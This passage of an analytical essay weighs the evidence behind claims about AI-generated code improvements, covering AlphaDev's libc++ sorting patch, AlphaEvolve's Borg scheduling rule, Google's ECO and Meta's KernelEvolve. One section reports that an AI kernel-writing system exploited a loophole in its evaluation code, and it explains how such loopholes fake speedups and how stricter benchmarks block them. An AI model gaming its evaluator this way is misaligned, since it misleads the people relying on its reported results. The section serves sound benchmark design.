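Some benchmarks are now designed to measure acceptability directly. FrontierCode 2.0, which the AI coding company Cognition released in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the highest result in Anthropic's own comparison. The tasks and grading differ from METR's, so comparing the two results doesn't measure progress, but the best models still often produce changes that a maintainer would not accept.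 This kind of benchmark also only predicts a maintainer's decision and doesn't make anyone responsible for the code afterwards.

LLVM's *AI Tool Use Policy* (2026) lets contributors use any tools they like, but a person must read and check all AI-generated material before asking others to review it. That person counts as the author, must be able to answer questions about the work, and should say if AI tools produced a substantial part of it. The policy bars AI agents from acting in the project's spaces without human approval. It is mainly meant to protect reviewers' time, and says a contribution should be worth more to the project than the effort of reviewing it.

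D118029 would have met most of these conditions four years early. Gelmi disclosed where the routines came from, took responsibility for them throughout, and could explain why they would slow down sorting when each comparison takes a long time. The patch was also worth the reviewers' time, since a small amount of code would run in millions of programs. Few AI-written patches are as valuable, and maintainers who face hundreds of them will have to spend less time on each. A merge in 2026 may therefore be weaker evidence than this one was, unless the record shows that someone asked similar questions.

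## Benchmarks and the cause of the speedup

The review of AlphaDev's patch did not establish how much of the speedup came from the swap move and how much from branchless code in general. Benchmarks can help answer that only if they compare the new routines with the right baseline.

### Two tests with different baselines

DeepMind timed AlphaDev's programs in two ways, the first of which it built for the search itself. Each measurement timed a program on 10,000 random inputs, so a three-element sort processed 30,000 random integers. Mankowitz and colleagues took 1,000 measurements, spread over ten machines during training and over 100 for the final comparisons. They reported the fifth percentile, the time that only 5% of measurements beat, because most disturbances on a computer can only slow a program down. They also calculated a 95% confidence interval for each result.

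The final results of this test cover programs that sort lists of varying length. AlphaDev's program for lists of up to five elements took 5.8% less time than the human benchmark, and the one for up to three took 3.9% less. The confidence intervals are far apart, so random noise doesn't explain the difference. But DeepMind did not contribute these programs to libc++. The library received routines for exactly three, four and five elements, and for those the paper mainly compares the number of instructions:

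| Elements | Human sorting network | AlphaDev's shortest | Basis of the libc++ patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 18 | 17 | 17 |
| 4 | 28 | 28 | 28 |
| 5 | 46 | 42 | 43 |

Danila Kutenin, who worked on Google's replacement of the library's sort, explains the instruction counts for the human-written routines in *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond*. Each value needs one instruction to load it and one to store it. Each step that puts a pair in order needs four: a copy, a comparison and two conditional moves. Five values and nine steps therefore take 10 + 36 = 46 instructions. Each swap move saves one copy, and the five-element routine in the patch uses three of them, so it takes 43 instructions.

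The paper's headline gains, up to 70% for five elements and roughly 1.7% for more than 250,000, come from the second test. DeepMind ran libc++'s own benchmark suite before and after the patch on Intel Skylake, AMD Zen 2 and ARMv8 processors, with 32-bit integers, 64-bit integers and floating-point numbers. A 70% reduction in time makes the new routine more than three times as fast. The full results for five elements range from 59% to 79%, so "up to 70%" slightly understates the largest gain.

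The instruction counts compare AlphaDev's programs with branchless sorting networks, but the 70% speedup is measured against the library's old code, which had many jumps. A reader who sees "42 instructions instead of 46" near "70% faster" could easily assume that the shorter code caused the speedup.

### Why the gain shrinks in a full sort

The supplement to the paper by Mankowitz and colleagues gives the results for every list length. These are the reductions in time for 32-bit integers:

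| Elements in the list | Intel Skylake | ARMv8 | AMD Zen 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 55.2% | 51.0% | 60.2% |
| 4 | 63.9% | 57.5% | 69.9% |
| 5 | 70.9% | 61.0% | 69.7% |
| 16 | 9.1% | 4.6% | 2.7% |
| 256 | 4.1% | 2.8% | 0.4% |
| 262,144 | 1.0% | 1.7% | no significant change |

The library sorts a long list by partitioning it repeatedly, which takes most of the time. It then finishes pieces of up to 30 simple values with insertion sort, which slides one value at a time into its place. Only pieces of five or fewer values go to the small routines, and few pieces are that short.

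In the Skylake column, the small routines ran 71% faster but the whole sort ran only 1.0% faster, which suggests that these routines had taken roughly 1.4% of the total time. No speedup of the routines could have saved more than that.

The 1.7% is the ARM result for 32-bit integers. Across all nine combinations of processor and data type, the patched library ranged from 2.8% faster to 1.2% slower at 262,144 elements, with a median of about 1% faster. The 1.2% slowdown is for floating-point numbers on Skylake, where the patched library was no faster at any tested length of 16 elements or more.

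Small sorting routines can slow down a full sort. Justine (2023), in *Understanding DeepMind's Sorting Algorithm*, translated the libc++ patch into C and built a complete sort around it, which sorted 255 megabytes per second on an Intel Core i9. Removing the small routines, so that insertion sort handled every piece of up to 32 values, raised the speed to 275 megabytes per second.

### What a wrong guess costs

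A processor starts work on later instructions before it has finished the earlier ones. When it reaches a jump that depends on a comparison, it has to predict which way the program will go. If it predicts wrongly, it discards that work and restarts from the right place, typically losing ten to twenty clock cycles. When the numbers being compared are random, both outcomes are about equally likely, so the processor often predicts wrongly.

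The old libc++ routine for five elements sorted the first four, then moved the fifth down past its neighbours until it was in order. The code needed a jump after each comparison because the result determined whether to continue.

Branchless code computes both possible results and selects one. *Branchless sorting of trivially relocatable types* (2026) gives the example of a two-value sort that copies both values, compares them once, and uses the result to choose which copy goes in each position. For ordinary integers, the compiler turns these choices into a couple of conditional moves on Intel and AMD processors, or the equivalent select instructions on ARM, so the processor has no branch to predict.

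Benchmarks from a later change to the library suggest how much the processor's guessing mattered. Vaish (2022), in *std::sort*, timed the old code on lists of four integers. It took 5.4 nanoseconds per element when the values were in random order and 1.5 when they were already sorted. Sorted values save the old code a few comparisons, but that probably can't account for most of a gap that large. On sorted values, every jump also goes the same way each time, so the processor learns to guess correctly.

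AlphaDev's four-element routine took about 2.0 nanoseconds per element on random values in DeepMind's Skylake test. Branchless code takes about the same time whatever the order of its input, so the old routine may well have been faster on short lists that were already sorted. DeepMind's published benchmarks used only random data, so they could not show this.

### The dispute over the cause

Mankowitz and colleagues did not say how much the branchless code and the swap move each contributed. In April 2022, more than a year before their paper appeared, Kutenin wrote in *Changing std::sort at Google’s Scale and Beyond* that the gains reported in the LLVM review came mostly from the switch to branchless code. Cutting the routine from 18 instructions to 17, or from 46 to 43, would be unlikely to show up in benchmarks.

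The instruction that AlphaDev removed copies a value from one register to another. A modern processor can usually do this by changing its record of which register holds what. Ullrich and Hack (2024) note in *Synthesis of Sorting Kernels* that such a copy doesn't use the units that do the calculating. The instruction still takes up space in the instruction cache and some of the processor's capacity to decode instructions, so removing it could help a little in some programs.

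DeepMind's own results support Kutenin. The time for the patch's four-element routine fell by 57% to 75%, a larger reduction than for the three-element routine on every processor and data type. The swap move can't have contributed to that gain, because the four-element routine doesn't use it.

The ARM results are similar evidence. An x86 instruction overwrites one of its inputs, so a program often has to copy that input first. ARM's select instruction can write its result to a third register, and Justine's ARM version of the three-element sort needs no copies. The swap move therefore has no copy to remove on ARM, yet the patch cut the time there by about half for three elements and about 60% for five.

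DeepMind's best evidence is a correlation of 0.98 to 1.00 between length and running time, which its researchers found by generating and timing many correct branchless programs of different lengths. But the longer programs could contain extra instructions of any kind, including comparisons and conditional moves, which take longer than copies. The correlation therefore doesn't show that removing one copy saves any time.

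Branchless sorting networks were not new either. In *Applying Sorting Networks to Synthesize Optimized Sorting Libraries*, Codish, Cruz-Filipe and colleagues (2015) used them to sort the short pieces inside quicksort, the partitioning method that `std::sort` is based on. They found that the significant speedups came from conditional instructions and the processor's ability to run several instructions at once, and that the networks had no real advantage in the number of comparisons and swaps.

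It is still reasonable to credit the AlphaDev project with the whole gain. AlphaDev generated branchless programs itself, and the old routines had stayed in libc++ for more than a decade although the better technique was available. Without the project, they might have stayed longer. That makes the project the cause of the improvement, but it doesn't show that the swap move produced the speedup.

### Tests that separate the two causes

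A fair test needs three versions of the same routine on the same machine: the older version with jumps, an ordinary branchless network, and AlphaDev's network. Comparing the first two measures the effect of removing the jumps, and comparing the last two measures the effect of the swap move.

Ullrich and Hack, two computer scientists at Saarland University, ran this comparison for three elements while testing their own method of finding sorting routines. They timed each version on random inputs, first alone and then inside a quicksort that used it for the shortest pieces:

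| Version | Instructions | Alone | Inside quicksort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with jumps | 23 | 27.7 ms | 829 ms |
| Ordinary branchless network | 18 | 6.6 ms | 778 ms |
| AlphaDev | 17 | 6.7 ms | 787 ms |
| Fastest routine from Ullrich and Hack's search | 17 | 5.8 ms | 759 ms |

Removing the jumps cut the time by 76%. AlphaDev's version was then about 1% slower than the ordinary network in both tests, although it had one fewer instruction.

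A 1% difference in these benchmarks is probably meaningless. For four elements, AlphaDev's routine and the ordinary network have the same number of instructions, yet their times differed by 2% when run alone and by 0.6% in the opposite direction inside quicksort. The three-element results are consistent with the swap move having no effect on speed.

Ullrich and Hack also put the three-element routines into a merge sort, where AlphaDev's version was 1.6% faster than the ordinary one. But this time the compiler had translated the ordinary version without conditional moves, so the comparison again mixes the two causes.

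In *On Nature paper about sorting algorithms*, the programmer zeux (2023) ran the last two steps of the three-element network a billion times, with and without the removed copy instruction, on an AMD Ryzen 7 5900X. Each pass took six clock cycles as a separate function, four inside a loop, and three when the values stayed in registers. These counts were the same with and without the copy.

Nobody seems to have published the same comparison for five elements, where AlphaDev's version saves the most instructions. Ullrich and Hack timed AlphaDev's five-element routine at 16.2 ms and their own best at 14.8 ms, but did not include an ordinary network of conditional moves. Removing three or four copy instructions could have a small effect, although removing one does not. A large effect is unlikely, because in DeepMind's results the five-element routine gained only slightly more than the four-element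 routine, which has no swap move.

Some later studies can't isolate the cause of the speedup because of their baselines. ElAarag (2025), for example, put AlphaDev's networks for six, seven and eight elements into a merge sort, which became at least 1.5 times as fast as a classical merge sort on random data. That gain could have come from using sorting networks in general, rather than AlphaDev's in particular.

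### Shorter programs are not always faster

Ullrich and Hack's search found all 5,602 of the shortest three-element programs that use only copies, comparisons and conditional moves. Each has the same number of instructions as AlphaDev's. The fastest took 5.8 ms and the slowest 10.9 ms, so the number of instructions is little help in choosing a program. Speed depends a lot on which instructions a program uses and how long each waits for the results of others. The slowest program had two more conditional moves and two fewer copies than the fastest.

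In *Shorter and faster than Sort3AlphaDev*, Neri (2023) describes an ordinary three-element sorting network in plain C++ that is longer than AlphaDev's version but faster. Current compilers turn it into 18 instructions, compared with AlphaDev's 17. Neri timed both on random selections from the 13 possible orderings of three numbers, including ties, and the C++ network was 1.07 to 1.29 times as fast, depending on the processor and compiler. Neri does not claim to have invented it and thinks somebody has very likely written it before.

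The result only partly held up in Ullrich and Hack's test. They timed the best of Neri's routines at 7.1 ms on its own, slightly slower than AlphaDev's 6.7 ms, but it was slightly faster inside quicksort. The ranking of good branchless routines seems to depend on the machine, the compiler and the surrounding code. Mimicry AI's *faster sorting beyond deepminds alphadev* reports a three-element routine that takes 13% to 41% less time than AlphaDev's on most processors. Ullrich and Hack found the company's routine slower than AlphaDev's for three elements and faster for four.

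DeepMind also gave an example in which AlphaDev's solution to a competitive programming problem had 29 instructions, compared with 13 in the human solution. AlphaDev's solution still ran about 12% faster because it replaced slow multiplications with additions and subtractions.

Neri also disputed DeepMind's claim that no program shorter than 17 instructions sorts three numbers. Neri's counterexamples are a 14-instruction program with a loop and a 15-instruction program without branches that works only for non-negative numbers. Both use instructions outside the set available to AlphaDev, and Ullrich and Hack confirmed DeepMind's result within that set. They also proved, through two weeks of exhaustive search, that an ordinary network for four elements is already as short as possible, so AlphaDev could not have beaten the human program there.

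Their method also found a shortest three-element program in 97 milliseconds on a laptop, while AlphaDev took about six minutes on Google's specialised chips. For five elements, it took 11 minutes, compared with about 17 hours for AlphaDev. The method relies on rules designed specifically for sorting, and its inventors already knew from AlphaDev that shorter programs existed. Still, finding such routines evidently does not require reinforcement learning.

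### A larger gain from a published method

Removing jumps from the partitioning step has far more effect on long lists. In ordinary quicksort, the program compares each value with a chosen value, the pivot, and jumps according to the result. A good pivot splits the list in half, which makes the result of each comparison as hard to guess as possible.

BlockQuickSort, a method by Stefan Edelkamp and Armin Weiß, separates comparing values from moving them. The program takes a block of perhaps 64 values, compares each with the pivot, and records each result as a single bit without branching. It does the same at the other end of the list. Then it uses the bits to find the values on the wrong side and swaps them.

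Vaish added this method to libc++ on 22 December 2022, eight months after the AlphaDev merge, and reported gains of up to 50% on numbers. For 262,144 random 32-bit integers, the time fell from 62.6 to 30.1 nanoseconds per element. In DeepMind's Skylake test, AlphaDev's routines reduced a similar starting time of 61.4 nanoseconds to 60.8. On long random lists, the published, human-designed method saved about fifty times as much time as the AlphaDev patch.

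Unlike DeepMind, Vaish also published results for non-random data, and some of these are much worse. Sorting 262,144 integers already in ascending order took 45% longer than before, and sorting a list of identical values took nearly twice as long. Both were still very fast, at under 1.5 nanoseconds per element. Whether the change helps a particular program depends on how often its data arrives almost sorted, which a benchmark of random integers does not measure.

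### Bias in small measured gains

The patch should make no difference in the libc++ benchmark for one-element lists, because both versions of the library return without sorting. But DeepMind measured a 7% improvement for one 32-bit integer on Skylake and a 4% slowdown on ARM, both with p-values that round to zero. The supplement dismisses the slowdown as noise. The LLVM merge record describes the gains as statistically significant for test cases from one element to 262,144.

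A p-value measures how often random variation between runs would produce a difference this large. It doesn't rule out a consistent difference caused by something other than the algorithm, and the position of code in memory can cause one. Processors fetch instructions in fixed-size blocks, and a loop may run more slowly if it straddles two blocks. Deleting a single instruction shifts all the code after it, which may make an unrelated loop start or stop straddling two blocks.

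In 2009, Todd Mytkowicz and colleagues varied details that should not affect a program's speed, such as the order in which the build process joined its files or the total length of the text settings that the operating system passes to it. Both can move code or data in memory. The effect on speed was sometimes large enough to make a compiler optimisation look helpful in one set-up and harmful in another.

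This bias remains when researchers repeat a measurement with the same layout or run the same compiled file on 100 machines of the same type. They can reduce it by building the program many times with different layouts and averaging the results.

Layout could produce a difference of 1%, but it could not plausibly produce a gain of 70% on three kinds of processor. The patch gained about 1% on long lists, and the difference between AlphaDev's three-element routine and an ordinary sorting network was about the same. The gains on long lists are still believable because the library calls the small routines when sorting them and most of the nine results show a gain, but the exact percentages are less reliable.

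### Speedups that come from the evaluator

Reported speedups for AI-written graphics processor kernels have contained much larger errors. In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system for writing such kernels and reported very large speedups. Outside programmers reran some of the code and found that it was far slower than reported or did not do the whole calculation. The company acknowledged that its system had exploited a loophole in the evaluation code.

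Loopholes in a benchmark can make a kernel appear faster than it is. For example, an evaluator might run a trusted kernel to get the right answer, free the memory that held it, and then give the same memory to the candidate for its output. A candidate that calculates nothing will then appear to return the right answer almost instantly. Timing can also be wrong, because a graphics processor works separately from the main processor. If the timer stops when the main processor has handed over the work, it misses most of the calculation.

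A search that rewards speed tends to find loopholes in the benchmark, since a kernel that skips the work runs faster than one that does it. A stricter benchmark therefore fills the output memory with wrong values before each run, uses new, unpredictable inputs, and waits for the graphics processor to finish before it stops the clock. It also needs a good baseline, because a kernel can pass every check and be ten times as fast as a careless implementation, yet slower than the library that engineers would otherwise use.

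## Gains measured in production

The value of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rule depends on how full Google's machines stay after Borg has used it to place many jobs. Timing the rule on a test machine would show almost nothing about this, since the formula takes only a few arithmetic steps. How full the machines stay also depends on the jobs people submit, so Google had to estimate the gain across its whole fleet.

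### The machines that the rule favours

The rule is meant to reduce stranded resources, such as memory left over on a machine with no free processor cores. Computer scientists call this placement problem vector bin packing. The machines are bins, the jobs are items, and each has two sizes, processor capacity and memory. Finding the best packing is impractical for large numbers of items, even if they are all known in advance. Borg has to place jobs as they arrive, so it relies on a heuristic.

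AlphaEvolve started from the heuristic that Google was already using. Let *c* be the job's share of a machine's free processor capacity, and *m* its share of the machine's free memory. In the formula that Novikov and colleagues published, the machine's score is

−(*c* + *m* + *m*/*c* + *c*/*m*)

and the highest score wins, although Borg also takes other objectives into account. The table shows the scores of three machines for a job that needs 2 CPUs and 8 GB of memory.

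| Free on the machine | *c* | *m* | *c* + *m* | *m*/*c* + *c*/*m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 CPUs, 16 GB | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | −3 |
| 4 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.625 | 4.25 | −4.875 |
| 16 CPUs, 64 GB | 0.125 | 0.125 | 0.25 | 2 | −2.25 |

The two fractions at the end of the formula measure balance. They add up to 2 if the job takes the same share of both resources, and to more otherwise. The machine with 4 CPUs and 64 GB comes last because the job would take half its CPUs but only an eighth of its memory. That would leave 28 GB for each free CPU, up from 16 GB, and bring the machine closer to having stranded memory. The other two machines have 4 GB per free CPU before and after.

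The terms *c* and *m* favour machines with plenty of room, so the 16-CPU machine wins. A machine with exactly 2 CPUs and 8 GB free would score only −4, although the job would fill it completely. Some well-known packing heuristics instead choose the tightest fit.

A perfectly balanced machine never scores below −4, because neither share can exceed 1. Once one share is about 3.7 times the other, the two fractions alone add up to more than 4, so the machine scores lower than any perfectly balanced one, however much room it has.

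The lopsided machine still gets jobs that suit it. A job that needs 1 CPU and 16 GB of memory scores −2.5 there, compared with −5.5 on the small machine and about −4.6 on the large one. The rule sends ordinary jobs elsewhere, which keeps the lopsided machine's spare memory free for jobs that need it.

Favouring roomy machines could also leave large jobs without a machine. Once the first job is on the 16-CPU machine, no machine has room for a job that needs all 16 CPUs, even though the small machine could have taken the first job. How often this happens depends on Google's mix of jobs and on Borg's other objectives.

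### From the simulator to the fleet

Google's simulator allows a very clean comparison because it can test two rules on the same historical jobs and machines, which isn't possible on the real fleet. But a simulator leaves out some effects, such as users submitting more work when they notice spare capacity.

A search that tries many formulas on the same snapshots will find some that fit those snapshots by chance. The later test on unseen data guards against this, and in that test the winning formula still beat the rule used in production. The formula also has no constants that the search could have tuned to the snapshots, which makes a chance fit less likely.

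After releasing the rule to the entire fleet, Google measured an average recovery of 0.7% of the fleet's total capacity, equivalent to 7,000 machines in a fleet of a million. If 7% of the fleet's capacity had been stranded before, the rule would have recovered a tenth of that. Novikov and colleagues don't give the stranded share before or after the release, or explain how they combined processor capacity and memory into one figure. If the rule freed a lot of memory but very little processor capacity, the benefit would depend on which one Google was short of.

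The paper doesn't give the simulator's prediction either, so it's unclear how closely the fleet measurement matched it. A prediction of 0.7% would strongly support the simulator. If the prediction was 1.5%, the measurement confirmed only that the new rule was better.

### The missing baseline

After the full release, no part of the fleet still used the old rule, so the capacity it would have stranded had to be estimated. Novikov and colleagues do not describe how this was done.

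The simplest method is to compare the fleet before and after the release, but the workload may also change in that time. Suppose stranded capacity fell from 10% of the fleet to 9.3%. If users had switched to smaller jobs, which are easier to pack, stranded capacity might have fallen to 9.6% even under the old rule, and the true gain would be 0.3% of the fleet. If jobs had become harder to pack, the true gain could be well above 0.7%.

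Google could instead have run current jobs through the simulator with the old rule. This would keep the baseline up to date, but the result would rely on the simulator that the fleet measurements were supposed to confirm. Google could also have left the old rule running in some clusters (groups of machines that Borg manages together) for part of the release, which would have given the best evidence of the three.

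The baseline matters more as time passes. The rule suits Google's workloads and capacity, which change as Google buys new machines and runs more AI. Its advantage over the old rule could grow or disappear, and a long-run average would hide either trend. Google's engineers might also have improved the old rule by now, and comparing the new rule with the 2024 version would then overstate AlphaEvolve's contribution.

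The average could hide differences between sites. A 0.7% gain everywhere would produce the same figure as a 1.4% gain in half the fleet and none in the other half. If some clusters did worse under the new rule, Google could save more by switching them back. The figure has no error bars, so the uncertainty could be a tenth of a percentage point or much more.

Novikov and colleagues also do not report waiting times. Recovered capacity is useful only if jobs can use it soon enough, and a rule that packs the average job better could still make very large jobs wait longer.

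The rule beat the old one in two simulated tests, and Google would have had little reason to keep a rule that wasted machines, so none of these gaps is a reason to think it doesn't work. The evidence that it recovers 0.7% rather than, say, 0.4% or 1% is much weaker.

### Control groups and switching

A concurrent control group would answer most of these questions. Google would keep the old rule on some randomly chosen clusters and use the new one everywhere else during the same weeks. It would have to assign whole clusters rather than individual jobs, because jobs within a cluster compete for the same machines, and the gaps left by one rule would affect the other's results.

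Suppose stranded capacity fell from 10% to 9.1% in the clusters with the new rule, and from 10% to 9.8% in the control group. The rule's estimated effect is the difference between the two drops, 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 percentage points. This subtraction cancels out changes that affect both groups equally, such as a seasonal shift in users' jobs.

The variation between clusters would also provide the error bars. The number of clusters matters more than the number of machines, because machines in the same cluster share the same jobs. A million machines in 20 clusters are closer to 20 independent observations than to a million.

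Keeping a control group takes little capacity. If the rule saves 0.7%, Google would lose 0.035% of its total capacity by withholding the rule from 5% of the fleet. A small permanent control group would also show whether the rule's advantage changed over the years.

If the clusters are too different to compare with each other, Google could switch the rule on and off within each one on a random schedule and compare each cluster with itself. But jobs stay where the previous rule put them, sometimes for a long time, so engineers would have to ignore the data from just after each switch and make each period long enough for most jobs to be replaced by new ones. In either design, recording how long jobs wait would show whether the rule gained capacity by making large jobs wait longer.

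Meta has published much more about how it makes such comparisons. *Detecting Tiny Performance Regressions at Hyperscale* (Wang, Chow and colleagues, 2025) describes ServiceLab, which tests the old and new versions of a service on reserved servers before release. It records production requests and replays them to the version under test. For large services, it can detect slowdowns as small as 0.01%.

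Meta's engineers ran millions of experiments to find out which machines are comparable. Results from two machines varied about as little as repeated runs on one machine if the two shared an instance type, processor architecture, operating-system version and data-centre region, and had the processor's automatic speed boost turned off. The speed and manufacturer of the memory mattered less. The effect of location suggests that even a controlled trial of the Borg rule should spread both groups across the same regions.

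ServiceLab would be unsuitable for testing a placement rule because it measures one service at a time, and the rule's benefit appears only when many jobs compete for the same machines.

### The smallest change a fleet can detect

Meta also has a system, FBDetect, that looks for slowdowns after release. Yoon, Wang and colleagues (2024) report that it monitors around 800,000 series of measurements from hundreds of services and can detect an increase in processor use of 0.005%.

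The smallest detectable change is proportional to √(σ²/*n*), where σ² is the variance of the measurements and *n* is the number of samples. Halving it therefore takes four times as many samples, and even Meta does not have enough servers to rely on larger samples alone. In a simulation, Yoon and colleagues needed samples from 50 million servers to detect an increase of 0.005% in a program's total processor use.

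FBDetect avoids this problem by measuring subroutines, the small units that make up a program. If a subroutine accounts for 0.1% of the total and grows by 0.005 percentage points, its own use has risen by 5%. Measurements of a single subroutine are also much less noisy than measurements of the total. In the simulation, this reduced the required number of servers to 50,000.

The thresholds that Meta uses in practice vary a great deal:

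| What FBDetect monitors | Smallest change it looks for |
|---|---|
| Platform for PHP code, on over half a million servers | 0.005 percentage points |
| Platform for Python code | 0.03 percentage points |
| Advertising services | 0.1 percentage points |
| Invoicing service, on 16 servers | 0.5 percentage points |
| Maximum throughput of whole services, without subroutine data | 5% of the previous level |

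The gain from the Borg rule may be hard for Google to measure, even though it is 140 times the smallest of these thresholds, because stranded capacity belongs to a whole machine and engineers can't trace it to a subroutine. The closest comparison is probably the last row of the table, where Meta looks only for changes of 5% or more. Whether 0.7% of the fleet stands out depends on how much stranded capacity normally varies from week to week, which Google has not reported.

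Extra samples reduce only random noise. Server failures, maintenance, load spikes and shifts in traffic can change the measurements on thousands of machines at once. Yoon and colleagues found that such events would give ordinary change-detection methods a false positive rate of 99.7% at Meta. Moving code from one subroutine to another also causes false alarms, because the second subroutine appears to slow down although the program's overall speed hasn't changed.

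FBDetect compares the latest few hours or days with a recent baseline period, usually about ten days, so little else has time to change. For many services it then checks whether the change lasts. The Borg rule had been running for over a year when Google announced it, and by then a comparison with the weeks before its release would have been much less reliable.

Small effects are worth measuring in a large fleet. Meta's PHP platform has about 800 slowdowns a year, and the median one raises processor use by 0.048%. The smallest tenth, which raise it by 0.005% to 0.01% each, would together have wasted around 4,000 servers.

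### The Gemini kernel

AlphaEvolve's tiling heuristic for Gemini is easier to evaluate because its effect is limited to one kernel. Google collected matrix shapes from the kernel's users, gave AlphaEvolve half of them for its search, and kept the other half to test whether the heuristic worked on shapes not used in the search.

The average speedup of 23% is relative to a heuristic that Google's experts designed. Novikov and colleagues report a "corresponding 1% reduction" in Gemini's total training time. It's unclear whether the average covers all the shapes or only those kept for testing. If it includes the shapes used in the search, it may be slightly too high.

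Together, the two percentages show how much of the training time this kernel took. "23% faster" has two common meanings:

- If the kernel takes 23% less time, saving 1% of the total means that it took 1/23 of the training time, or about 4.3%.
- If the kernel runs at 1.23 times its old speed, it takes 1/1.23 = 81.3% of its old time, a saving of 18.7%. It then took 1/18.7 of the training time, or about 5.3%.

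The kernel therefore accounted for roughly 4% to 5% of training, and even an infinitely fast version could not have saved more than that. This estimate is rough because the 1% saving is rounded. If the true saving was between 0.5% and 1.5%, the kernel's share could have been between about 2% and 8%.

The estimate of 4% to 5% also assumes that Google's average weights each shape by how much time it takes in training. Suppose the kernel spends 10% of its time on one shape and 90% on another, and these times fall by 40% and 6% respectively. The plain average is 23%, but the kernel's total time falls by only 9.4%.

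The word "corresponding" leaves open whether Google measured the 1% or calculated it from the kernel's share of training time. A calculation could overstate the saving if the chips sometimes do this work while waiting for data from other chips, since finishing early would not help then. Measuring the saving would be simple because training repeats nearly the same step many times. Engineers could alternate between the two heuristics, run a few hundred steps with each, and compare the times. Both versions calculate the same thing apart from rounding, so the test would do no harm.

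A 1% cut in training time is still worth having, since it shortens a 100-day run by a day. Novikov and colleagues write that the gains from their system improving its own infrastructure and models are "moderate" so far, and that each round of improvement takes months.

Google also reports a saving in engineers' time, but less consistently. The white paper compares days of automated experiments with "several months of dedicated engineering effort", while in the announcement Novikov and colleagues compare them with weeks of expert work. Neither document explains the basis for its estimate. Both estimates have the same problem as the 0.7% figure, since nobody did the same job both with automated experiments and with engineers alone.

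### ECO's merges and rollbacks

Google has published a fuller record for another AI system, ECO, which makes many small improvements to existing C++ code instead of discovering new algorithms (Lin, Maas and colleagues, *ECO*, 2025). ECO searches the company's code for inefficiencies similar to those collected from past code changes, such as copying an object unnecessarily. It concentrates on functions that use a lot of processor time, and a language model writes a fix for each case. Automated tests and a second check by the model filter the fixes before the people responsible for the code review them.

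Google has merged over 6,400 of these changes, which altered more than 25,000 lines of code. Lin and colleagues put the savings at several hundred thousand normalised cores, a unit based on the speed of one processor core on a reference machine. Google later rolled back fewer than 0.5% of the merged changes.

Reviewers rejected between roughly a quarter and a half of ECO's fixes before release, depending on the type of fix. They approved about 40% of the fixes for unnecessary copies without asking for anything, but only about 5% of those for repeated lookups in a data structure called a map. The map fixes often required the model to reorganise larger pieces of code, and it sometimes accidentally changed the code's behaviour. The low rollback rate therefore depends heavily on human review.

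ECO's savings have a better baseline than the Borg rule's. A profiler regularly samples what programs across Google's fleet are doing and records which version of the code each is running. Services adopt new versions gradually, so for a while machines with and without a change run at the same time, much as in a controlled trial. Engineers can then check whether processor use falls as the change spreads.

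The comparison is not randomised, however. Services that update early may differ from those that update late, and a new version usually contains many other changes. Lin and colleagues also don't give error bars for the total. Still, they explain how they measured the savings, and the total comes from thousands of separate changes, so a mistake about one of them would have little effect on it.

A low rollback rate is evidence that the changes did little noticeable harm, but not that they saved anything. Google rolls back a change if it causes errors or slows something down, but has no reason to roll back one that has no effect. In ECO's small benchmarks, many edits had almost no effect, and at least one compiled without errors but slowed the program to about 3% of its original speed. These tests used an early Gemini model, and Google has since moved ECO to newer ones.

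A reviewer's mistake caused one of the rollbacks. ECO had correctly removed a repeated map lookup, but the reviewer preferred a different C++ function, and Google merged that version instead. The reviewer's version looked reasonable, and the problem became clear only in production, when processor use rose sharply and Google had to withdraw the change.

### KernelEvolve's gains on different inputs

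Meta's KernelEvolve searches for faster code much as AlphaEvolve does, but it writes whole kernels. The kernels are used mostly in the models that choose advertisements, and they run on NVIDIA, AMD and Meta's own MTIA chips.

*KernelEvolve* (KernelEvolve Team at Meta, 2025) reports that individual kernels ran 1.25 to 17 times as fast as the versions in PyTorch, a standard software library for AI. The speedups depended heavily on the baseline and the input. At the input size Meta uses in production, a kernel for convolution, which slides a small filter along a sequence of data, was 2.3 times as fast as PyTorch's direct method but only 1.62 times as fast as a workaround that engineers commonly use. On a much wider input that Meta had not optimised for, the kernel ran at about half the speed of the workaround.

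Results can also reverse from one chip to the next. A kernel that converts identification numbers was about four times as fast as PyTorch on one generation of MTIA chips when processing 50,000 items at once. On the next generation, it ran the same number of items at 0.8 times PyTorch's speed. Meta's software checks the size of each input and uses PyTorch where the new kernel would be slower, so a kernel's best result applies to only some of the work.

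Another kernel shortens users' activity histories. In tests, it was up to 14.5 times as fast as the old code, with the largest gain when no history needed shortening. In benchmarks of the complete production process, the speedup was twofold.

Meta's *KernelEvolve* (2026), a post on the company's engineering blog, reports performance gains for whole models. One advertising model handled over 60% more requests on NVIDIA chips than a version that already used an optimising compiler and the chip maker's own libraries. Another trained more than 25% faster on MTIA chips. These gains are more informative than kernel timings because they reflect everything else the model does.

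Meta's gains are hard to compare with Google's 0.7%. A model that handles 60% more requests needs 37.5% fewer chips for the same traffic. If it used 1% of Meta's chips before the change, the saving would be less than 0.4% of the fleet. Meta doesn't say what share of its chips the model used, and it reports neither error bars nor the number of kernels it had to withdraw.

### AI agents in Meta's efficiency programme

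By April 2026, Meta was using AI agents both to improve efficiency and to fix slowdowns (*Capacity Efficiency at Meta*, Meta, 2026). Some agents write code for improvements that engineers have identified. Others respond when FBDetect finds a slowdown, which happens thousands of times a week. These agents examine the change that caused the slowdown, write a correction, and send it to the engineer who made the change.

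Meta's programme has recovered hundreds of megawatts of power, enough for hundreds of thousands of American homes. That total includes work by engineers and older tools, and Meta does not say how much came from the agents. It also does not say how often engineers accept the agents' corrections or how many accepted corrections later fail.

The agents may also make rollback counts harder to interpret. When a change caused a slowdown, engineers used to either roll back the change or accept the slowdown. If an agent can repair the code within an hour, engineers will roll back fewer changes, even if just as many cause problems.

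## What a long operating history shows

According to the AlphaDev paper by Mankowitz and colleagues, computers run basic algorithms such as sorting and hashing trillions of times a day. This suggests that if AlphaDev's routines were wrong, somebody would have noticed since April 2022. The figure covers all sorting and hashing, and the share handled by the three libc++ routines is unknown. If we suppose they handle a trillion lists a day, the strength of the argument depends on some simple mathematics and three assumptions.

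### The rule of three

Suppose each use of a program fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The chance that *n* uses all succeed is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. A long run of successes would be unlikely if *p* were large, so statisticians ask how large *p* could be before the chance of such a run falls to 5%:

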